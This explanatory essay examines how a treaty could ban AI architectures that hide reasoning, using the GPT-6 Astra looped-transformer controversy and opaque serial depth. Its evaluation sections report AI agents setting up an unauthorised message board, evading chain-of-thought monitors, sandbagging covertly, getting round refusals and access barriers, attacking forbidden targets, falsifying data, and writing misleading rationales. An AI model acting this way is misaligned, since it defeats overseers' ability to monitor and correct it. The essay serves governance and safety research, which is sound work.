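# An international ban on deploying harmful AI architectures, and how the harm could be shown

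## What a ban on an AI architecture would have to settle

An international ban on an AI architecture would be a treaty in which states agree to forbid deploying AI systems with a named design once they have evidence that the design is harmful. No such treaty is in force. The prohibitions that governments have adopted or drafted so far mostly concern uses of AI rather than designs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the example of the European Union's AI Act, which outlaws public social scoring and subliminal manipulation regardless of which model a company uses.

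Pressure for international limits on AI has been growing. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A year later, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that company leaders' warnings make international legal work urgent. That same month, a dispute broke out over the design of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) described safety researchers' alarm at a news report that OpenAI had built the model in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

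### What an architecture is

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation, and its architecture specifies which computations it performs and how each feeds into the others. Nearly all leading systems use an architecture called the transformer, which processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed series of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers using the previous layer's output for that token and earlier ones. The model uses the final layer's numbers to pick the next token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Engineers call one run through the layers a forward pass.

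A forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps because the model has a fixed number of layers. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a result that emerges in layer 80 can feed layers 81 to 100, for this token and for later ones, but it cannot return to layer 1 unless the model writes it out. The written words then re-enter at layer 1, and the model can build on them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this text as a form of working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through it at some point.

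A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes how the model keeps writing and rereading this text until it is fairly confident of its answer or reaches a cap on thinking time. Companies adopted the method because it lets models reason for longer. Linch calls the safety benefit accidental. Because the text is in ordinary language, people can read it, and so can weaker models that people have more reason to trust.

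A model's behavior depends only partly on its architecture. During training, a developer adjusts the model using examples and rewards, and the resulting numbers are called weights. Training one architecture twice on different data can produce two sets of weights that behave quite differently. People can also use the same weights for different purposes, such as translation or fraud. Deployment, which the proposed treaty would forbid, means putting a trained model to work, whether for the public or inside the company that built it.

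Researchers can also change the architecture itself. Meta's 2024 "Coconut" paper showed that a model could reason without translating the intermediate steps into words (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*). Reasoning or messages that stay in numbers like this are informally called neuralese.

### Five things to fix

A treaty banning an AI architecture has to settle which systems belong to the banned class, what act it forbids, what proof of harm it requires, how the parties check that the others comply, and how they can later change the list of banned designs.

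A ban needs to define the prohibited class of architectures clearly enough that an engineer can tell whether a given model belongs to it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends drawing two boundaries, one where a system is clearly acceptable and one where it clearly is not, and then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way, since a system that acquires more computing power for a harmless goal might count. Copying itself without approval is easier to define because it is an identifiable action. An architecture also seems easier to define, because it is specified by which computations feed into which others.

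A treaty could not rely on the popular term "neuralese", because it has several meanings, which *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) traces. In 2017 it meant the lists of numbers that AI agents learned to pass to each other. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) extends it to any AI reasoning or communication that people cannot see or understand. Under the wider meaning, the ban would cover an ordinary transformer whose English had drifted into a private code, even though its architecture had not changed.

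States could forbid companies to develop such a system, to use it internally, or to release it to the public. A ban on development would cover even small laboratory experiments like Coconut. A ban on release alone would still let a company use the system for its own research, which is part of the concern. Microsoft, for example, wants governments to set graduated boundaries for autonomous AI research and development, which a company can do without releasing anything. Banning both internal use and public release would address this while still allowing experiments. A participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of August 2026, described a drawback of this approach. By the time a model is ready to deploy, its makers have put great effort into it and have strong reasons to ship it. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating an enormously expensive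 training run, so the participant expected companies to settle for half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" the problem.

Compliance would be hard to check because a customer who sees only a model's answers cannot reliably tell how the model computed them. The public learned about GPT-6 Astra's design from an anonymous source. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Verifying a rule on architecture would require some access to the code or to the machines that run it.

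The parties would also have to settle how to update the list of banned designs, because engineers can invent a new design in months and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Microsoft proposes that legislators create legal powers in advance and let governments use them gradually, starting with demands for information, testing, safeguards and monitoring, and moving up to restrictions on computing power where necessary. The proposal is aimed at dangerous capabilities, but the same steps would suit a suspect design, since the parties could ask for data before they had grounds for a ban. They would need a way to remove designs from the list too. For example, researchers may one day learn to read a model's internal numbers well enough that neuralese no longer hides anything, and there would then be no reason to list it.

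### Three meanings of "harmful"

What counts as proof depends on what the parties mean by harm, which can be injury already caused, a higher probability of injury, or the loss of a safeguard.

An example of harm already caused might be the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baronchelli, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, writes that some 1,200 agents had set up a message board without permission and used it to share over 70,000 messages and files. Logs and forensic work can establish facts like these. To attribute the intrusion to an architecture, investigators would also have to show that models of another design, with the same training and permissions, would probably not have done it, which is much harder. The agents left messages in words, and according to Hashim, many observers criticized OpenAI's supervision,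 saying it could have intervened much sooner if it had monitored the chains of thought better.

To show that a design raises the probability of injury, testers have to compare it with another design. They could give two models that differ only in design a thousand opportunities each to sabotage a task. If the model with the old design sabotages the task undetected 20 times and the model with the new design does so 60 times, the new design has tripled the rate in the test, and the next question is whether the test resembles real work. A participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggested that a new architecture might make little difference to the first model that has it, but speed up the growth of unwritten reasoning from one generation of models to the next. Testers would then need several generations to see the effect, and by then the industry could be too committed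 to the design to give it up.

The loss of a safeguard is different again, because the system may be behaving well. Suppose a developer replaces a model that writes out its reasoning with one that keeps it in numbers, and no accident follows. The developer has still lost a way to catch misaligned behaviour. Hashim recounts that in 2025, reading chains of thought helped OpenAI catch such behaviour in a model it was training. Whether or not there have been accidents, anyone claiming this kind of harm has to show that the safeguard used to work, that it no longer works with the new design, and that nothing equally good has replaced it.

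Much of the worry about neuralese is of this last kind. It is probably the easiest of the three to demonstrate and the most demanding for states to act on, since they would be banning a design that may never have hurt anybody.

### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof (who must produce the evidence) from the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be). In a dispute over a ban, the burden could fall on the party that wants the ban or on the party that wants to deploy the architecture.

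Standards for showing harm can be roughly ordered by how much evidence they require. Precaution requires the least. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Under that standard, a credible mechanism might be enough, such as the argument that a model able to loop its calculation internally has less need to write anything down. The balance of probabilities, the ordinary test in civil suits in English-speaking countries, is stricter and requires that the claim be more likely true than not. A well-run comparison of two designs could meet it.

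The International Court of Justice sets a standard of proof near the top of the range when one state accuses another of something very grave. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the court required evidence that is "fully conclusive". In an earlier case, the United States held Iran responsible for a mine that had damaged an American warship, and pointed to other mines from the same waters whose serial numbers matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

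That last standard should not apply to the whole of an architecture treaty. The court developed it for accusations against states. A finding that a design is harmful is not an accusation against any state, so the parties could put a design on the list on much weaker evidence. But a charge that a government was secretly running a banned system would probably have to meet something close to the court's standard.

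The standard of proof also depends on whether it is worse to ban a harmless design or to allow a harmful one. Banning a harmless design means losing its benefits. Scribner cites a study of July 2026 in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents using text. They were also as much as 14.6% more accurate and used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. A state will want a reason to give up gains that large. Supporters of precaution can answer that a ban can be lifted later, whereas some of the injuries they fear would be permanent.

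Who bears the burden of proof may matter even more than the standard of proof. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would place the burden on developers. Once experts have defined a line precisely, the company must prove before deployment that its system will not cross it, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before starting up. The post concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this. If companies carry the burden for behaviour in general, the result comes close to a ban on the whole present generation of systems, including old designs. If states carry it, they need evidence that companies hold, and a firm can avoid a ban by withholding it. A treaty could divide the burden. The state would have to show that a model belongs to a suspect class and that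 overseers have lost something as a result, and the developer, who has the model and the test results, would have to show what replaces the loss.

### Why not regulate use instead?

The main objection to all this is that harm comes from training and use far more than from design. The same transformer can draft a contract or a phishing email, and what it is inclined to do depends largely on the examples and rewards its developer chose. Even the readability of a chain of thought is mostly a matter of training. Korbak and colleagues list four ways in which overseers could lose it, and three have nothing to do with architecture:

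- heavy training that rewards only correct answers, under which the text may drift away from legible English;
- direct training on the chain of thought, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, after which it may reflect the model's actual decisions less faithfully;
- indirect pressure, as when a developer rewards final answers for looking good and so alters the reasoning text as well, because some of the same weights produce both.

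A ban on designs would cover only the remaining one, a novel architecture. A treaty that banned nothing else would still allow the other three ways of reaching the same result.

Defenders of a rule on design reply that a rule on use works only if somebody can notice the use, and that some designs remove the means of noticing it. Korbak and colleagues observe that models that reason in numbers limit what overseers can see, even when nobody has trained them in a way that encourages concealment. A developer who finds a model's written reasoning deteriorating during training can go back to an earlier version, but there may be no readable version to go back to if the design never required the reasoning to appear as text.

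This argument seems right, but it covers only designs that prevent overseers from seeing how a model reasons. It is no reason to ban an architecture for being powerful or cheap. It also depends on the chain of thought being valuable enough to protect by treaty, and Korbak and colleagues are cautious about its value. A model can do its harmful reasoning internally and write an innocent chain of thought, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. In 2025 they asked developers to consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and to document the decision if they deployed it, but they did not ask for a prohibition.

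Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct that, Scribner reports, forbids its own models to reason or communicate in neuralese. The legal limits the company asks governments to set apply instead to dangerous capabilities, whatever the model's design.

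## Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra: a design accused of harm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Researchers say its recurrent depth, which means running the same internal layers several times before the model writes anything, makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI has tested Astra at length and published much of what it found, so the case gives a fair idea of what a government could prove today about a suspect design.

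### How a looped transformer works

Engineers also call a model with recurrent depth a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). Nanbeige has 22 layers. It passes each token's list of numbers through all 22, as an ordinary transformer would, then sends the result through the same layers again. It picks the next token only after the second pass. Each token therefore goes through 44 layers, while the model needs only 22 layers' worth of stored weights.

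The looped design directly saves memory for weights, because an ordinary model with 44 different layers would need about twice as many weights in those layers. The looped model does as much arithmetic per token as the 44-layer one and needs as much working memory for earlier tokens, because a layer produces different numbers on its second run. Developers can also use the saving to improve performance. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, equal numbers of weights and equal working memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

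The developer chooses the number of loops. Nanbeige's makers stopped at two because further loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes. The Universal Transformer, which introduced the basic idea in 2018, could vary the number of loops by token, giving harder tokens more computation. Researchers trained a 2025 recurrent-depth model with a randomly varying number of loops, and whoever runs it can now choose 8, 32 or 64.

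Looping matters for monitoring because it lets a model work out more before it writes. If a 100-layer model runs through its layers twice, a result from layer 80 can go back to layer 1 once without appearing in the text. Without looping, the model would have to write down at least one intermediate result to do a calculation that takes 150 steps in sequence. With looping, it can do the whole calculation between one token and the next. It may still write the intermediate result, and training largely determines whether it does. An ordinary transformer with 200 different layers could also do the calculation without writing anything down.

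### Looping is not full latent reasoning

Meta's Coconut allows much longer chains of unwritten computation than a looped transformer. Instead of writing a token, it can feed the numbers from its final layer back in as the next input, many times in a row. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates the longest unwritten chain for each design. For a looped transformer, it is the length of one loop times the number of loops. For Coconut, it is the length of a whole forward pass times the number of reasoning steps that stay in numbers. With 100 layers, two loops give a chain of 200 layers, while 50 of Coconut's steps give 5,000. Coconut can also put off producing a token, which the looped model has to do after its last loop.

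Some designs fall in between, such as the "full-bandwidth" transformer of August 2026, which writes a token at every step but also passes the final numbers for that token to the next forward pass. A reader would see text throughout, but a second stream that nobody can read would run alongside all of it.

An engineering shortcut could have a similar effect on a looped model. A transformer stores numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. To save memory, a developer could let a token's later loops overwrite what its first loop stored. The next token's first loop could then continue from the previous token's later loops, and the chain of unwritten reasoning would grow with the length of the text, however few loops each token gets. Counting loops is therefore not enough to measure how much reasoning a design can hide, so proposed definitions measure the longest unwritten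 chain instead.

### The report of 1 September and OpenAI's answer

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* said that a technique behind the model's better performance would also make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. According to Hashim, the article's anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, responded that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

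Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. The closest thing to a written version of that red line was a 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to think hard before adopting an architecture without a readable chain of thought. Its authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the paper's lead author called a move to architectures that reason in numbers "probably most worrying" among the threats to monitoring.

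Pachocki replied to the report within hours. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the causes did not depend on architecture.

He did not say whether Astra loops. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report and says it did not intend for Astra to write out less of its reasoning. But Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. A treaty body would first need to know whether the model belongs to the suspect class,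 and the public evidence about Astra still comes from an anonymous source and some partial statements by company staff.

The factor of two is reassuring because it puts Astra far from Coconut, but it could still be a large change. Developers of ordinary transformers have added depth slowly, and Redwood Research considers that even a doubling through looping would equal years of that growth. GPT-4 is also an odd baseline, because the argument is about how Astra compares with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has given no separate figure for Sol.

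Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Several experts told Kahn they were alarmed less by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, which could lead other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. If that is the harm, it is mostly in the future, and no test of Astra can prove or disprove it.

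### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the main set of tests, Astra does a task and another model, the monitor, judges how Astra did it, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score is the share of cases with such behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% gets 0.72.

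OpenAI varied what the monitor was given. With only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when given everything, but it did better on Astra when given only actions and outputs.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol and leaving more of them empty or nearly empty. When the two models' chains were equally long, the gap was much smaller. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the patient offers an opinion. In those tests, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it.

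OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra succeeded considerably more often than Sol. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning were much harder to evade. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect any attempt by Astra to underperform covertly on a test. It found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning in innocent text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

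On most measures of behaviour, though, Astra did better than Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
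| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. The last row comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, so Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way. In difficult simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

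Part of the drop from 73 to 34 in the coding figures could come from the loss of monitorability itself. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the model's chain of thought, and a model that writes less gives the judge less to flag. The hacking exercises do not have this problem, because an attack on a forbidden target is visible in the model's actions.

On these numbers, a government would have a weak case that Astra had raised the probability of injury. It would have a much stronger case that a safeguard had been lost, and most of the evidence would come from the company that built the model.

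### How much Astra can do without writing

If the remaining risk is limited to tasks that need little written reasoning, it matters how large those tasks can be. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without a chain of thought. The AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It added that Astra's figure may be inflated if its training data included some of the problems.

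*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a broader estimate, based on 37 sets of tasks that Astra was told to answer immediately. The horizon was hard to estimate because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, and the suite had too few long tasks to show the limit of its ability. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but the uncertainty range had practically no upper limit.

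When ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, were added and Astra was assumed to fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because that method discards the model's best results. The overall judgement is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

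The imaginary tasks are an uncomfortable basis for a number that might one day support a ban. The assumption behind them is fairly reasonable, since Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, but the estimate depends on the number of sets added and their length. Across the combinations tested, the middle estimate ran from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Horizons also varied widely by subject. Among the sets that gave a usable figure of their own, they ranged from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions.

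Even the low end is far ahead of what the same team had expected. *Think Fast*, their earlier paper, used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes in September 2026 and may already have reached 30.

### Did the design cause it?

The pattern of the gains is the best public evidence against the architecture. Looping should help with problems that require many steps in sequence but should do little for remembering facts. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka summarises, found that reusing layers in smaller models improved their multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information they stored.

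Astra's results without written reasoning look similar in places. It scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, and 100% on a task that involves following a chain of lookups, compared with 63%. But it gained only 6 points over GPT-5.5 on sudoku, which also takes many steps, while it gained 25 points on a set of graduate-level science questions that draw heavily on knowledge. A larger or better-trained model would also improve on many of these tasks.

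Raschka doubts that looping is to blame. He argues that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller sibling of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people would conclude that Sol is that much less interpretable. This argument explains shorter chains of thought well, but it less easily explains why Astra remained harder to monitor at equal length in the two sets of tests.

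OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not drive the rise in controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. A more controllable model could in principle show overseers what they want to see. On the AI Security Institute's test, Astra followed the instructions 93% of the time and Sol 48%. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and that this had not happened with its earlier models.

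That finding counts against the architecture as the cause, because a design that stays the same throughout a training run cannot by itself explain a change during the run. But a deeper model might still respond differently to the same rewards. OpenAI also reports that controllability rises with the ability to work without writing, which extra depth should increase, so the architecture could have contributed indirectly. The statement in the system card covers only controllability, whereas Pachocki made a broader claim about causes and gave no data for it.

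Redwood Research says the cause of the fall in monitorability is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributing factor. That seems about right. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the training data mix, how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and apparently the architecture, so comparing the two models shows only the combined effect of these changes. The evidence might satisfy a precautionary standard, but it does not show that looping is more likely than not the main cause.

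### A comparison that would isolate the design

To separate the effect of the design from other causes, a developer would have to train several models on the same data with the same rewards. One could be an ordinary transformer with 50 layers, another could run 50 layers twice, and a third could have 100 different layers and no loop. If the looped model and the 100-layer model were both harder to monitor than the 50-layer one, and by the same amount, the cause would be depth, and a treaty that banned loops would not address it. If only the looped model was harder to monitor, the cause would be the loop. If all three scored alike, training would be the suspected cause. Raschka criticises the full-bandwidth study for omitting a comparison like the one with the 100-layer model, which leaves it unclear whether the shorter reasoning came from the new design or would have come from any larger model.

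The models would also have to be equally capable, because more capable models write less anyway. *SMELT* shows how to come close to this. It ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. It then restored the lost weights by adding "experts", parts of the network that the model uses only when needed. *SMELT* built models with up to 54 billion weights this way and measured their efficiency. The same models could also be put through monitoring tests like OpenAI's.

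A cheaper experiment would use the 2025 model that can run with 8, 32 or 64 loops. Testers could raise the number of loops while keeping the weights fixed, so that data and training stayed identical, and see whether the written reasoning became less informative. The experiment would not show what happens when a developer rewards a model over a long period for using its loops well. The model also has only 3.5 billion weights, and results from small models can be misleading. In a study of looping that Raschka reports, the ordinary transformer performed best at the smallest size, but a looped design matched or overtook it at larger sizes.

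University groups and government institutes could run the small experiments. Only a handful of companies can train several near-frontier models to compare them, and these companies have the most to lose from the result. To address this conflict of interest, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to publish evidence, about every six months, on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. The evidence would include results from internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public. They would need more time than outside experts had with Astra. The AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, and it makes no claim about the model's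 overall monitorability.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues have already examined the transparency of one unusual design in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which Redwood Research cites in its work on depth. A diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. An examiner has to decide whether the half-finished drafts count as readable reasoning, a question that never comes up with an ordinary transformer. A body assessing designs for a treaty would probably need a separate study of this kind for each new family of architectures.

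### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

During the September controversy, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that readable chains of thought were always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop for safety. He thought they were worth trying to preserve, but said that any strategy that depends on their staying readable will eventually fail, and that the field should not make their legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if a safeguard is useful now and has no replacement, the field should not break it early just because it may fail later.

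Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reaches a conclusion close to Achiam's for different reasons. In July 2026 he attended a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring where some participants wanted to ban recurrent architectures. Potts thinks the ideal behind such a ban, that a model should do all its thinking in text, is unattainable. Every forward pass is already a complex calculation that nobody sees, including the one that processes the question before the model has written a word. Models can also write reasoning that does not reflect the real causes of their answers. Potts argues that if overseers have to understand the internal numbers anyway, researchers should work on tools for reading them.

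This is a strong argument against relying on the chain of thought alone, but a weaker one for allowing deeper models now, because the tools are not ready. Potts says he does not expect the work to be easy and has little confidence that existing methods will be enough. He also considers chain-of-thought monitoring useful at present, perhaps even critical. A ban that lapsed once the tools were ready would be compatible with most of what he says.

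OpenAI is investigating replacements, including monitors that read a model's internal activity, but admits it is quite unsure whether they will work. It also says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit.

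## Opaque serial depth: defining an architecture precisely enough to prohibit it

A treaty that banned looped transformers by name would miss an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, which can calculate for just as long without writing anything. A more exact rule would limit how long this unwritten calculation can last. Three researchers at Google DeepMind defined a measure of this length, opaque serial depth, in March 2026. Redwood Research published a more specific definition in September, a week after Astra's release.

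### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a model as a circuit of gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not need each other's results can run at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

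Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but a depth of only three: four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, which is 10 for a thousand numbers and 20 for a million. The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function (1 + 1 = 2 steps). The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function (1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps). The output multiplies and adds four numbers (1 + 2 = 3 steps), for a total depth of 9.

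Opaque serial depth measures hidden reasoning as the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids every point marked as interpretable, meaning that people can read what passes through it. In an ordinary chatbot, every written token is such a point, so the count restarts with each token, and an hour of written reasoning is no deeper than its longest single forward pass. If the model feeds its internal numbers back in instead of words, the count continues from one pass to the next.

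How fast opaque serial depth grows depends on the architecture. In a standard transformer, it grows in proportion to the number of layers and very slowly with the length of the text. In some older networks, which pass a running state from each token to the next, it grows with the number of layers plus the length of the text. With latent reasoning, it grows with the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps. If a model has a permanent memory that stores internal numbers, the depth has no limit, because the model can fetch a result, work on it further and store it again indefinitely.

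Complexity theory gives a reason to think this matters for safety. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve some problems that longer calculations can, including a general form of planning. A model with low opaque depth should therefore struggle to plan much before it writes. But these results describe what happens as problems grow, and do not identify a depth at which secret planning becomes possible.

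The definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model, and nobody has a practical way to find it. Anyone can write down one such circuit and count its depth, which gives an upper bound. If a treaty set a limit of 20,000, a developer could prove compliance by producing a circuit of depth 15,000. An inspector who produced one of depth 25,000 would not have proved a violation, because a shallower circuit may exist. A numerical limit would therefore work much better if the developer had to prove compliance than if an accuser had to prove a violation.

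### What counts as readable text

A model's opaque serial depth depends on which points in its computation count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Testers can check whether observers can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Or they can look at how the developer trained the model, since text that began as an imitation of human writing probably keeps its human meaning. They concede that both methods involve judgement calls.

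Redwood Research turned the argument about training into rules. Text breaks up an opaque path only if it meets these conditions:

- The model started out as a predictor of material that people can understand, and the text started out as a sample of such material. Code, images and audio qualify, and so does text from other models that meet the conditions.
- The developer has not added outputs that lack an inherited human meaning. Coconut fails here because it passes on raw numbers. So does "abstract chain of thought", a 2026 technique in which a model reasons in new symbols that belong to no language.
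- The developer has not altered the model to treat the text as some other kind of data.
- Training does not send corrections back through the text. Developers usually train a model by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the calculation and adjusts whatever contributed to it. Adjusting the tokens in this way would turn them into whatever helps the next step, regardless of what they mean to people.

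The rule about other kinds of data closes a loophole. A natural language autoencoder translates a model's internal numbers into a passage of text and back. A developer could put one between every two steps of a latent-reasoning model and claim that the model reasons in English. But if the passages are long enough to restore the numbers almost perfectly, the English only carries those numbers from one step to the next.

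The two groups disagree about token superposition, in which a model passes on a blend of several candidate words instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as interpretable because it still consists of words. Redwood does not, because the human text used in training contains no such blends. If a model does this for 1,000 steps, its depth is 1,000 times as great under Redwood's rules. The treaty would therefore have to adopt one set of rules and name somebody to decide new cases.

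A ban would also have to define what counts as part of a system. Redwood includes everything that works on a task together, such as an agent's stored memories or a group of communicating agents, but excludes human users, outside software tools and ordinary training. If a model updates its own weights during a task, however, those updates count, because they can carry unreadable information from one step to the next.

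### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. The sequence length is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from sums. Each layer adds up the numbers in four lists at least as long as the hidden size, one after another, and in one list as long as the text. The 17 covers a shorter sum, the extra length of the widest list and various single steps.

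Suppose a model has 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the hidden size would add only 240 and doubling the length of the text would add 60, while doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

Suppose a treaty forbids deploying any general-purpose system with a depth above 20,000. The number is invented, but it is a little above current practice. Redwood found no open-weight model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000.

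| System | Calculation | Depth | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-layer transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 | Allowed |
| The same model, looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 | Allowed |
| The same model, looped four times | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 | Banned |
| The same model, with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 | Banned |
| Deepest open-weight model that reasons in text | Redwood's reported maximum | 17,000 | Allowed |

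The limit works well against latent reasoning. The system with 1,000 latent steps exceeds it by a factor of 258, so the parties could set the limit a hundred times too high and still ban that system. Looping is harder to regulate because there is no natural gap between the depths to allow and the depths to ban. The limit would let the 60-layer model loop three times but not four, and would let an ordinary transformer of the same width have up to 232 layers. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra would exceed the limit, since the company has given its depth only in relation to GPT-4's.

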